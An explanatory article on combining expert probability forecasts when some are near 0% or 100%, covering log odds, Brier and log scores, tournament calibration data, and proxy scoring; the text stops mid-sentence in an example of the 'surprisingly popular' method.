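# Pooling expert forecasts when some experts are nearly certain

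## What does pooling forecasts involve, and why do near-certain ones matter?

Pooling forecasts means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. Statisticians also call it forecast aggregation or opinion pooling, and people need it whenever they must act on conflicting forecasts. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a meteorologist whose weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, and who must give the governor of Florida a single number. A pooling rule is the formula that produces that number.

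Suppose five experts forecast whether an event will happen. Four give probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and the fifth gives 0.1%. A planner would probably prepare in much the same way given any of the first four forecasts, but might not prepare at all given the fifth. The fifth forecast is near-certain, meaning close to 0% or 100%. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell whether the expert knows something decisive or was careless with a small probability. Pooling rules treat the first four forecasts in broadly similar ways but differ in how they treat the fifth.

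### Odds and log odds

Part of the trouble is that a probability $p$ runs only from 0 to 1, so all near-certain forecasts fall in two narrow ranges at the ends. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they run from minus to plus infinity.

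| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | −1.73 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

Lowering a forecast from 10% to 1% moves it 9 percentage points, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% moves it 0.9. In log odds the two steps are about equal, at 2.40 and 2.31. Going on to 0.01% lowers the log odds by another 2.30, and each further tenfold cut lowers them by about the same amount. An exact 0% has log odds of minus infinity.

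Whether the fifth expert stands apart from the others therefore depends on the scale used. In probability, the fifth expert's 0.1% is 9.9 percentage points below the nearest forecast, 10%. The expert at 30% is slightly more isolated, at 10 points above the nearest forecast, 20%. In log odds, the same two gaps are 4.71 and 0.54, which puts the fifth expert much further from the others.

Log odds are more than a convenient stretching of the scale, because they measure evidence. By Bayes' rule, as Neyman sets it out, someone who learns evidence $E$ about an event $X$ should update like this:

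$$\ln\frac{P(X\mid E)}{P(\text{not }X\mid E)}=\ln\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}+\ln\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E\mid \text{not }X)}$$

The log odds after seeing evidence are the log odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it as in people who don't. One positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1% to about 1%. A second positive from an independent test of the same strength raises it to about 9%, and a third to about 50%. Each result adds 2.30 to the log odds, although the probability rises by 0.9 percentage points the first time and by about 41 the third.

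Read this way, the fifth expert's forecast is a large claim. If all five experts started from the same base rate (how often events of this kind happen, before any specific evidence), the fifth must have evidence against the event 111 times as strong as that of the expert at 10%. The expert at 10% needs evidence only about four times as strong as that of the expert at 30%. Real experts may start from different base rates, which could explain some of the gap.

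### Calibration and resolution

We can't tell much from a single outcome about whether 0.1% was a good forecast, since events with a true chance of 20% also usually don't happen. To judge forecasters, we need to check two things across many questions.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 90%, about 90 should occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines the term more broadly, requiring that the probabilities for a given set of events add up to the number that occur. This broader definition lets errors cancel, so a forecaster could say 0.1% far too often and make up for it by overstating other chances. Near-certain forecasts should therefore be judged by the narrower definition, which compares forecasts and frequencies separately at each stated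 probability.

An early example comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 forecasts of rain by the probability stated. When the forecast was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. In the next three groups the frequency rose to 10%, 29% and 40%, and when the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The high forecasts were much too high, but they still identified days when rain was more likely, since rain became more frequent at every step up the scale.

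That second quality is resolution, the ability to distinguish events that happen from events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018) call it discrimination in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who said 99% before every dry day and 1% before every wet one would have perfect resolution but would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value. A good forecaster needs both qualities, and both matter more when forecasts are near-certain. When justified, near-certain forecasts distinguish best between what will happen and what will not. Brier thought that the most useful forecasts generally fall in the extreme classes.

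### The Brier and log scores

Scoring rules combine the two qualities into one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For both, lower is better. (Many writers flip the sign so that higher is better.)

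| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If the event happens, the expert who said 0.1% does worse than the one who said 10% on either score. Under the Brier score the gap is modest, 0.998 against 0.81, because the worst possible score is 1. The log score has no upper limit, so the penalty for 0.1% is three times the penalty for 10%, and the penalty for exactly 0% is infinite.

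Brier's original version sums the squared differences over both outcomes, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst possible score. According to Merkle and Hartman, a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, scored forecasts this way. A score of 0.30 in that tournament corresponds to 0.15 on the scale used in the table. The Brier and log scores are both widely used. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its users by the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

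Both are also proper, meaning forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.72 by saying 17%, 0.80 by saying 5%, and 0.83 by saying 0%, so the rule rewards false certainty. Even a proper score stops encouraging honest forecasts when only the winner gets a prize. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that contestants in second or third place near the end of a tournament then have reason to declare 100% for an outcome they believe is 55% likely.

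The Brier score splits neatly into the two qualities of the previous section. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster says $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them on which the event happens. The average score on those occasions, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it, is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error. Averaging over all the forecaster's probabilities and rearranging the second term gives

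$$\text{Brier}=\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty},$$

where resolution is the average squared distance between each $q$ and the overall base rate $b$, and uncertainty, $b(1-b)$, is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. It follows that two forecasters with equal Brier scores on the same questions cannot differ by one being better at both. Merkle and Hartman add that the two qualities tend to pull against each other.

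An invented example shows where the two scores differ. Of 100 questions, 20 resolve yes. Ann forecasts 20% for every question. Ben forecasts 5% for 80 questions, of which 4 resolve yes, and 80% for the other 20, of which 16 resolve yes. Cleo sorts the questions into the same two groups as Ben but forecasts 0.1% for the first group and 99.9% for the second.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier | Log |
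|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.26 |
| Cleo | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.55 |

By the Brier score, Cleo is nearly as good as Ben and twice as good as Ann. By the log score, she is the worst of the three, behind someone who knows only the base rate, and almost all of her total comes from her eight misses. More data would not settle this, because proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. A pooling rule that passes near-certain forecasts through to the final number can therefore look fine in a study that uses the Brier score and terrible in one that uses the log score.

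### When does it pay to say 0.1% instead of 1%?

Under the log score, an expert who moves from 1% to 0.1% saves about 0.00905 if the event does not happen (0.01005 minus 0.00100) and pays an extra 2.303 if it does (6.908 minus 4.605). Metaculus gives its users the same two figures, rounded, as a warning about going from 99% to 99.9%. If the true chance is $q$, the move pays on average only when

$$2.303\,q<0.00905\,(1-q),$$

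that is, when $q$ is below about 0.0039, or 0.39%. Put differently, it takes some 254 events that fail to happen to make up for one that does. An expert who believes the chance is 0.5% should of course say 0.5%. But if the only choices were 1% and 0.1%, the log score would favour 1%.

In that case, 0.1% would get the better Brier score, since the break-even point is exactly halfway, at 0.55%. More importantly, the choice makes little difference to the Brier score. If the true chance is 1% and the expert says 0.1%, the average loss is 0.00008 in Brier score and 0.014 in log score. Saying 10% when the true chance is 10.9% is also an error of 0.9 percentage points and gives the same Brier loss, but the log loss is only 0.0004, about a thirtieth of the loss near zero. MacKay explains that the penalty for a small error of a given size is the same at every probability under the Brier score, but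 under the log score it is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

Which score is fairer depends on what the forecasts are for. Neyman recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, as an insurer or a dam engineer would. MacKay defends even its infinite penalty in some settings, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. Others avoid the problem by ruling out forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to consider that they might be mistaken. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so the fifth expert would be at the site's limit.

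### The families of pooling rule

The first two pooling methods in the list below, both kinds of average, are by far the most studied, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) traces the first to work by Stone in 1961 and describes its equal-weight form as the most popular way to combine expert forecasts. The other methods modify an average or the forecasts that go into it, and practitioners can use several at once.

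- The linear pool is the plain or weighted average of the probabilities, $\sum_i w_i p_i$, with weights that add up to 1.
- The log-odds pool averages the log odds instead and turns the result back into a probability, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.
- A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, with the median, the basis of Metaculus's community forecast, as the limiting case.
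- Capping replaces any forecast beyond a set limit, such as 1% or 99%, with the limit itself.
- Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from a reference point such as 50% or the base rate, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1.
- Weighting by track record gives a larger share of the average to experts whose earlier forecasts scored well.
- Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the frequency at which such statements have come true in the past.

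## How often are near-certain forecasts right, and where do they come from?

The attention that the fifth expert's 0.1% deserves depends partly on how often people who give such numbers are right. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that recruited thousands of volunteers for the IARPA tournament and won it. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses three years of the team's data, covering 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The researchers defined confidence as the highest probability that a forecaster gave to any outcome in each forecast, so 0% and 100% on a yes-or-no question both count as complete certainty.

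Overall, the volunteers were well calibrated: their confidence averaged 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were less well calibrated when they were nearly or completely certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty, which were 7.8% of the total, were right only 84% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster's favoured outcomes happen 84% of the time. The table shows how the forecaster's average score depends on the probability they give those outcomes.

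| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.160 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 0.157 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.147 | 0.52 |
| 84% | 0.134 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

As with Cleo's forecasts in the earlier example, the two scores rank the forecasts differently. Saying 99.9% does worse than always saying 50% by the log score, but much better by the Brier score.

Forecasts made with more than 95% confidence were generally no more accurate than those made with 86% to 95% confidence, and their accuracy fell furthest short of their confidence soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players who swing for a home run and risk striking out.

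An early claim of certainty was also bold because IARPA aimed for questions about events with a chance between 10% and 90%, and regarded the rest as too easy. Someone who was certain on the first day was claiming to know far more than the people who had picked the question. The screening was loose, though, and let through questions such as whether Britain would announce by the end of 2012 that it meant to leave the EU, and whether Iran would detonate a nuclear device before 2013. Still, the 84% mostly describes certainty about difficult questions, and people who are certain about easy ones are presumably right more often.

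Other tournaments have the opposite bias. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity that also included many short-range questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the early results. Simple algorithms did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Near-certain forecasts of "no" would look very accurate on such questions, even if the forecasters could not tell a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance.

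The half-million forecasts in the Good Judgment data are also less informative than they sound, because they cover only 344 questions. In a supplement on the second year of the tournament, Moore and colleagues count 9,008 forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% on 73 yes-or-no questions, an average of 123 per question. One unexpected outcome could therefore make dozens of people wrong.

This tournament has too few questions to check a claim of 0.1%. When a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 344 unrelated events, the chance that none happens is 71% if the true rate is 0.1%, but still 18% if the true rate is 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a single event.

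### Why certain forecasts can score well and still be unreliable

Of the 101,565 forecasts in the supplement, 8.9% were exactly 0% or 100%. Every question had some of these forecasts, and 61% of forecasters gave at least one. They were more common among superforecasters, the project's name for its top 2% of forecasters each year. Forecasts of 0% or 100% made up 9% of the median superforecaster's forecasts, compared with 2% of the median ordinary volunteer's.

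Forecasts of 0% or 100% scored rather well. Moore and colleagues examined 45,249 records, each covering one person's forecasts on one question. In 2,663 records, the person forecast only 0% or 100%. These records had a mean Brier score of 0.33, against 0.38 for the rest. The gap was wider among records with more than one forecast, at 0.19 against 0.32.

It may seem odd that forecasts can be so overconfident and still beat the rest. The scores appear to be on the tournament's doubled scale, where a certain forecast earns 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. If so, 0.33 means that these people were wrong about one time in six, much like the 16% in the main paper. On the ordinary scale, the two averages become 0.165 and 0.19, and the formula from the previous section splits the certain forecasters' score like this:

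$$0.165=\underbrace{(1-0.835)^2}_{0.027}+\underbrace{0.835\times 0.165}_{0.138}$$

The 0.027 comes from saying 100% when the right number was 83.5%. The 0.138 reflects how hard the questions were for the people answering them. The certain forecasters would have scored 0.138 if they had said 83.5%. A perfectly calibrated person who is about 75% sure of each answer scores about 0.19, the same as everyone else in the comparison. So exaggerating made the certain forecasters' score worse by 0.027, but being certain when the answer was easier to see made it better by about 0.05.

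People tend to choose well when to be certain. According to the supplement, forecasts of 0% and 100% cluster towards a question's closing date, when little time remains for anything to change. For example, it is hard to predict in January whether a prime minister will resign by 31 March, but usually easy on 30 March. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) studied 888,328 forecasts from all four years of the project. About 12% of them were at most 5% or at least 95% and were made within two weeks of the question's close. The paper calls these "lay-ups", after an easy shot in basketball.

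Forecasters who gave a 0% or 100% forecast at least once had no better Brier scores overall than those who never did, although they scored better on the questions where they gave one than on their other questions. A good average score for such forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a particular one should be taken literally, especially if it was made months before the deadline.

### Older studies of certainty

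Psychologists had found the same weakness decades earlier. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people who were 100% sure were right only 70% to 85% of the time. One of the textbook's examples is absinthe, a liqueur that many people confuse with amethyst, a precious stone. Participants were willing to bet money on their certainty. The answers already existed, so unpredictable events can't explain the errors.

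Experts on world affairs did no better. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports on a project of almost 20 years that collected predictions from experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not. People may therefore be more reliable when they are sure that something won't happen than when they are sure that it will. This is a reason for caution about Moore and colleagues' single figure of 84%, which combines forecasts of 0% and 100%.

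Tetlock's response scale explains part of the result. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. An expert who thought an outcome had a 3% chance had to give it either 0 or 1 point, and would sensibly choose 0. But if calibrated experts had only been rounding chances of 5% or less to zero, at most 5% of the events they rated at zero would have happened, whereas 15% did.

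Moore and colleagues put the average overconfidence of Tetlock's experts at 12 percentage points. It was above 20 points for long-range forecasts in the experts' own fields and only about 3 for short-range forecasts outside them. The Good Judgment volunteers were overconfident by only about 2 points on average. They had regular feedback, a proper score and questions that mostly closed within a year. These conditions nearly removed overconfidence in the middle of the scale, but when the volunteers were completely certain, they were still wrong 16% of the time, about as often as Tetlock's experts were wrong about events they had given little or no chance.

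### Can forecasters tell 1% from 10%?

A near-certain forecast may be too extreme and still be worth distinguishing from a less extreme one. To test this, Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and measured how much accuracy fell. Forecasts from 0% to 14% became about 7%, and those from 86% to 100% became about 93%. The table shows how the average error per question changed in these two ranges. A positive number means that accuracy got worse.

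| Forecasters and score | Mean change in error | Median change in error |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, Brier | +3.4% | −0.5% |
| All forecasters, log | −1.1% | −7.5% |
| Superforecasters, Brier | +85.8% | +32.2% |
| Superforecasters, log | +70.4% | +55.0% |

Treating all forecasts between 0% and 14% as the same did little harm to forecasters' Brier scores overall and improved their log scores. But it made superforecasters' forecasts much less accurate, so the difference between 1% and 10% is usually informative when it comes from a superforecaster.

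The test makes the contrast look sharper than it is, for two reasons. First, it reports changes as percentages of the original error, and superforecasters' errors near the ends of the scale were already tiny. When an event does not happen, raising a forecast from 1% to 7% multiplies the Brier score by about 50, but the increase is only 0.005. Second, the test scores every forecast as stated. Ordinary forecasters might know which of two events is less likely but give numbers that are too extreme for both. Rounding would then look harmless even though it discarded real information.

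Friedman once described the results more optimistically, saying that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. His comments, on an earlier conference paper from the same research, appear in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, a post by the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities. The published figures support his description well for superforecasters but poorly for everyone else.

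Neither version of the test covers probabilities as low as 0.1%. For the log score, Friedman and colleagues had to replace 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% to avoid infinite penalties, so the test can't measure differences below 1%. Even the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 equal categories across the whole scale, each about 9 percentage points wide. The same expert may make finer distinctions near zero than around 50%, which equal categories would not capture, but no tournament has yet shown that people can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

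### What leads people to give near-certain numbers

Some near-certain forecasts are based on information that other people lack. One tournament question was whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Once the cardinals had elected someone else, 0% was the only sensible answer, and anyone still at 10% had missed the news. Knowing that a parliament cannot legally vote before the deadline can justify near-certainty in the same way. Near-certain forecasts are concentrated near closing dates, and superforecasters readily make them, which suggests that such knowledge accounts for a good share of them.

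Overconfidence accounts for many of the other near-certain forecasts. Before each forecast, volunteers rated their own expertise on the question from 1 to 5. In the supplement, those who chose 5 gave the most forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. In the main paper, self-rated expertise had little relation to accuracy or calibration, so feeling like an expert apparently made people more willing to be certain without making them right more often.

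Training reduced average overconfidence. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a one-hour course in probability and some to teams that shared their reasoning online. Overconfidence averaged 4.3 points among untrained people working alone, 2.0 among trained people working alone, and 0.7 in trained teams. But accuracy still dipped near 100% confidence in all four groups, including untrained teams. Volunteers with three years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers.

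Near-certain forecasts can also come from rounding, which falls somewhere between honest belief and error. In Friedman and colleagues' data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10 percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of 5. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the total. That share is much higher than in Moore and colleagues' data, perhaps because Friedman and colleagues' sample includes superforecasters and leaves out people who forecast rarely. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, found that in the second year the average forecaster used only 22 different probabilities, about as many as there are multiples of 5 from 0% to 100%.

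Rounding can turn a sincere 3% into either 5% or 0%, which a pooling rule that works with log odds treats as very different answers. But the volunteers' certain forecasts were right only 84% of the time, and rounding cannot explain most of the misses. If calibrated forecasters rounded to the nearest 10 points, everything above 95% would become 100%, and their certain forecasts would still be right at least 95% of the time. If they rounded to the nearest 5 points, those forecasts would be right at least 97.5% of the time.

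People also misread questions and make slips. Some of the tournament's questions asked whether a leader would stay in office, as with Bashar al-Assad in Syria, and others asked whether a leader would leave, as with Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, so someone who skimmed the wording could easily enter the reverse of what they meant. Moore and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened, but it would have to be implausibly common to explain a failure rate of 16%.

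For a forecast of 0.1%, however, even rare slips matter. Suppose 99 out of 100 such forecasts are sincere and perfectly calibrated, and the hundredth comes from someone who meant 99.9%. The events will then happen about 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as stated. Readers therefore can't safely treat an event's probability as much lower than the chance that the forecaster made a mistake.

Forecasters may also exaggerate on purpose, even outside the winner-take-all contests that MacKay described. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who are scored with a proper scoring rule but also want to beat a rival, and shows that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

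Suppose two people forecast the same event, and each cares only about beating the other. The higher forecast wins if the event happens, and the lower one wins if it doesn't. One of them thinks the event is 70% likely and has no idea whether the rival will go higher or lower. An honest forecast of 70% wins about half the time, but a forecast of 100% beats any lower forecast whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

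When many people compete for one prize, exaggerating over a whole list of questions improves a contestant's chance of winning. Suppose there are ten independent events, each 90% likely. Someone who says 90% every time can expect an average Brier score of 0.09, and someone who says 100% can expect 0.10, which is only slightly worse. But the person who says 100% also has a 35% chance of a perfect score, which no honest contestant can match, so exaggerating is an excellent bet against a hundred honest rivals.

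The Good Judgment volunteers had less reason to gamble, because the project paid them a flat $150 or $250 a year for taking part. But it also ranked them on public leaderboards, and some early claims of certainty may have been attempts to reach the top.

### Asking for percentages or odds

The answer format can change people's estimate of a small probability more than anything they know about the event. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament. When it asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, the median answer was 5%, close to the 6% from the tournament's experts and above the 1% from its superforecasters.

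In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It first showed them ten examples of known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

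Both answers dropped by a factor of more than half a million. In log odds, the answer for extinction from any cause fell from −2.9 to −16.5, a drop almost three times as large as the gap between the fifth expert's 0.1% and the nearest colleague's 10%.

The follow-up survey changed both the format and the examples, and either could explain the result. People may lean towards whole numbers from 1 to 99 when asked for a percentage, and towards one in a million when the list of examples includes lightning and presidents. Readers debated these explanations in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One suggested showing the same rare events as percentages, or using the "1 in X" format with only common events as examples.

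An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities than the public. Another commenter replied that the effect could be far smaller for them and still matter, since even a thousandfold drop would greatly change a risk estimate. The survey did not test either group.

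Anyone who pools very small probabilities has good reason to ask every expert in the same format. If four experts filled in a percentage and the fifth completed "1 in X", much of the difference between their answers and the fifth's could come from the format.

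## Are forecasters who stand far from the crowd accurate, and do they sway others?

The fifth expert's 0.1% is both near-certain and outlying, meaning far from what the others say. A forecast can be one without the other. If the other four had all said 0.5%, then 0.1% would still be near-certain but would hardly stand out in percentage points, although in log odds the two are as far apart as 50% and 17%. Someone who says 60% when four colleagues say 5% is outlying but far from certain.

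Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, found that Good Judgment volunteers whose first forecasts were far from the crowd's were much less accurate than other volunteers. However, volunteers whose first forecasts were close to 0% or 100% were slightly more accurate than others.

### Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Judging forecasters by results takes time. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each, which is no help with a question about 2100. In 2017 Witkowski and colleagues proposed a way round the wait, called proxy scoring, which uses the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. It has four steps:

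1. Collect everyone's forecasts on a question at about the same time.
2. Combine them into a consensus forecast, $c$.
3. Give each person the squared distance between their forecast $p$ and the consensus, $(p-c)^2$, so that lower is better.
4. Average these distances over many questions.

To see why this might work, suppose the consensus is right, so that events it gives probability $c$ happen a share $c$ of the time. By the earlier split of the Brier score, a person who says $p$ can expect a score of $(p-c)^2+c(1-c)$. The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the people closest to the consensus have the best expected Brier scores. The consensus doesn't have to be exactly right on every question, since its random errors add roughly the same amount to everyone's score when scores are measured against the consensus. But if it is consistently too high or too low,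 people who share the crowd's mistake get better scores by this measure than people who avoid it.

The table gives the five experts' proxy scores, calculated in three ways. The first column of scores uses the plain average, 15.0%, as the consensus. The second extremizes that average by multiplying its log odds by 1.5, which gives 6.9%. The third uses the plain average again, but with the log score instead of the Brier score.

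| Forecast | Distance from 15.0% | Distance from 6.9% | Expected log score at 15.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.44 |
| 15% | 0.0000 | 0.0065 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.0025 | 0.0171 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.0224 | 0.0533 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.0223 | 0.0046 | 1.04 |

The fifth expert ties with the expert at 30% in the first column, ranks second in the second column and is by far the worst in the third. So the same near-certain forecast can look skilled or incompetent, depending on how the organizers build the consensus and which score they use. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), Witkowski and colleagues recommended an extremized average because their data suggested it was close to unbiased. Atanasov and Himmelstein also extremized by 1.5, after dropping the oldest forecasts and giving more weight to people who updated often.

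A related method, surrogate scoring, assumes that the crowd is biased and tries to estimate and remove the bias. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) tested it on more than 1,000 people who forecast over 100 geopolitical events. Scores calculated without the outcomes were close to the participants' true Brier scores.

### How well closeness to the crowd predicts accuracy

Three studies measured how strongly closeness to the crowd correlates with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein used 515 Good Judgment volunteers who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and compared proxy scores on one half with accuracy on both halves. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) had 175 people forecast 11 events at five fixed times, three weeks apart. Because everyone answered at the same times, nobody could gain by waiting for more news.

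Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used a simpler measure. They turned every answer into yes or no and counted how often each person agreed with the others. Their data included geopolitical forecasts, cancer diagnoses and a general-knowledge task.

| Study and measure | Correlation with accuracy, same questions | Correlation with accuracy, other questions |
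|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and Himmelstein, proxy score | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein, proxy score on first forecasts only | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, proxy score | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Kurvers and colleagues, agreement with others | 0.56 to 0.84 | – |

The last column is the fairer test because, on the same questions, anyone near the consensus will look accurate whenever the consensus happens to be close to the outcome. The correlation of 0.60 on other questions is still high. Volunteers' accuracy on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half, so proxy scores were a fairly good substitute for a real track record. The correlation with accuracy was only 0.27 for tests of reasoning ability and 0.00 for self-rated expertise. The lower figure of 0.44 is an average over all 462 ways of dividing 11 questions into groups of five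 and six, and accuracy on so few questions is largely luck.

Kurvers, quoted in Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at who makes the most accurate decisions in expert groups?*, explains the link between agreement and accuracy by saying that good experts are good in similar ways, while poor ones are bad in very different ways. But closeness to the crowd is a sign of skill only where the crowd is usually right. Suppose people make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, and most of them are right 70% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a typical colleague on 62% of questions (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. If the typical person is right only 40% of the time, the figures become 44% and 48%, so the better forecaster agrees with colleagues less often than the worse one does.

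Agreement on yes or no also reveals nothing about the fifth expert, who says "no" like the other four.

The evidence on near-certainty is weaker. Among the same 515 volunteers, the correlation between extreme first forecasts and accuracy was 0.19 on the same questions and 0.15 on others. People who gave extreme forecasts were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and their calibration was hardly any worse. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined all the measures that don't require knowing outcomes, the best predictor of accuracy was a first forecast close to the consensus, and the second best was an extreme one. A forecast can be both, since someone who says 4% when the crowd says 10% is close to the consensus and fairly extreme. They warn that extremity might have added little if they had extremized the consensus more strongly.

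None of this is evidence for favoring a forecast of 0.1% over one of 2%. The researchers measured extremity as distance from 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the two forecasts count as almost equally extreme, at 49.9 and 48 points. They also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which barely differs between the two.

### When the minority knows something

Proxy scores penalize forecasters who are right when the crowd is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that such scores may be poor at finding accurate people with unique views. In an earlier experiment, Himmelstein and colleagues found the scores slightly better at identifying bad forecasters than excellent ones.

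Atanasov and Himmelstein describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, of whom 19 give the same forecast and one gives a very different one. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, in which case their agreement should count for little more than one opinion. Suppose the base rate is 50%, 19 forecasters say 20% after reading the same report, and the twentieth says 2% based on independent evidence. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 49 to get 1 to 196, or about 0.5%, whereas the plain average is 19.1%. The twentieth forecaster's 2% is the closest of the 20 forecasts to 0.5%, but it gets by far the worst proxy score.

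The numbers alone don't distinguish this case from one in which the twentieth forecaster is wrong. One way to learn more is to also ask people what they think the others will say. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate it with a geography question: is Reno, Nevada, east or west of Los Angeles? Most of Nevada is east of most of California, so suppose 70% of people say east, and expect 90% of others to agree with them. The other 30% know that Reno is in fact further west. They also know that few people realize this, and expect only 15% to agree. The average expectation for "west" is then

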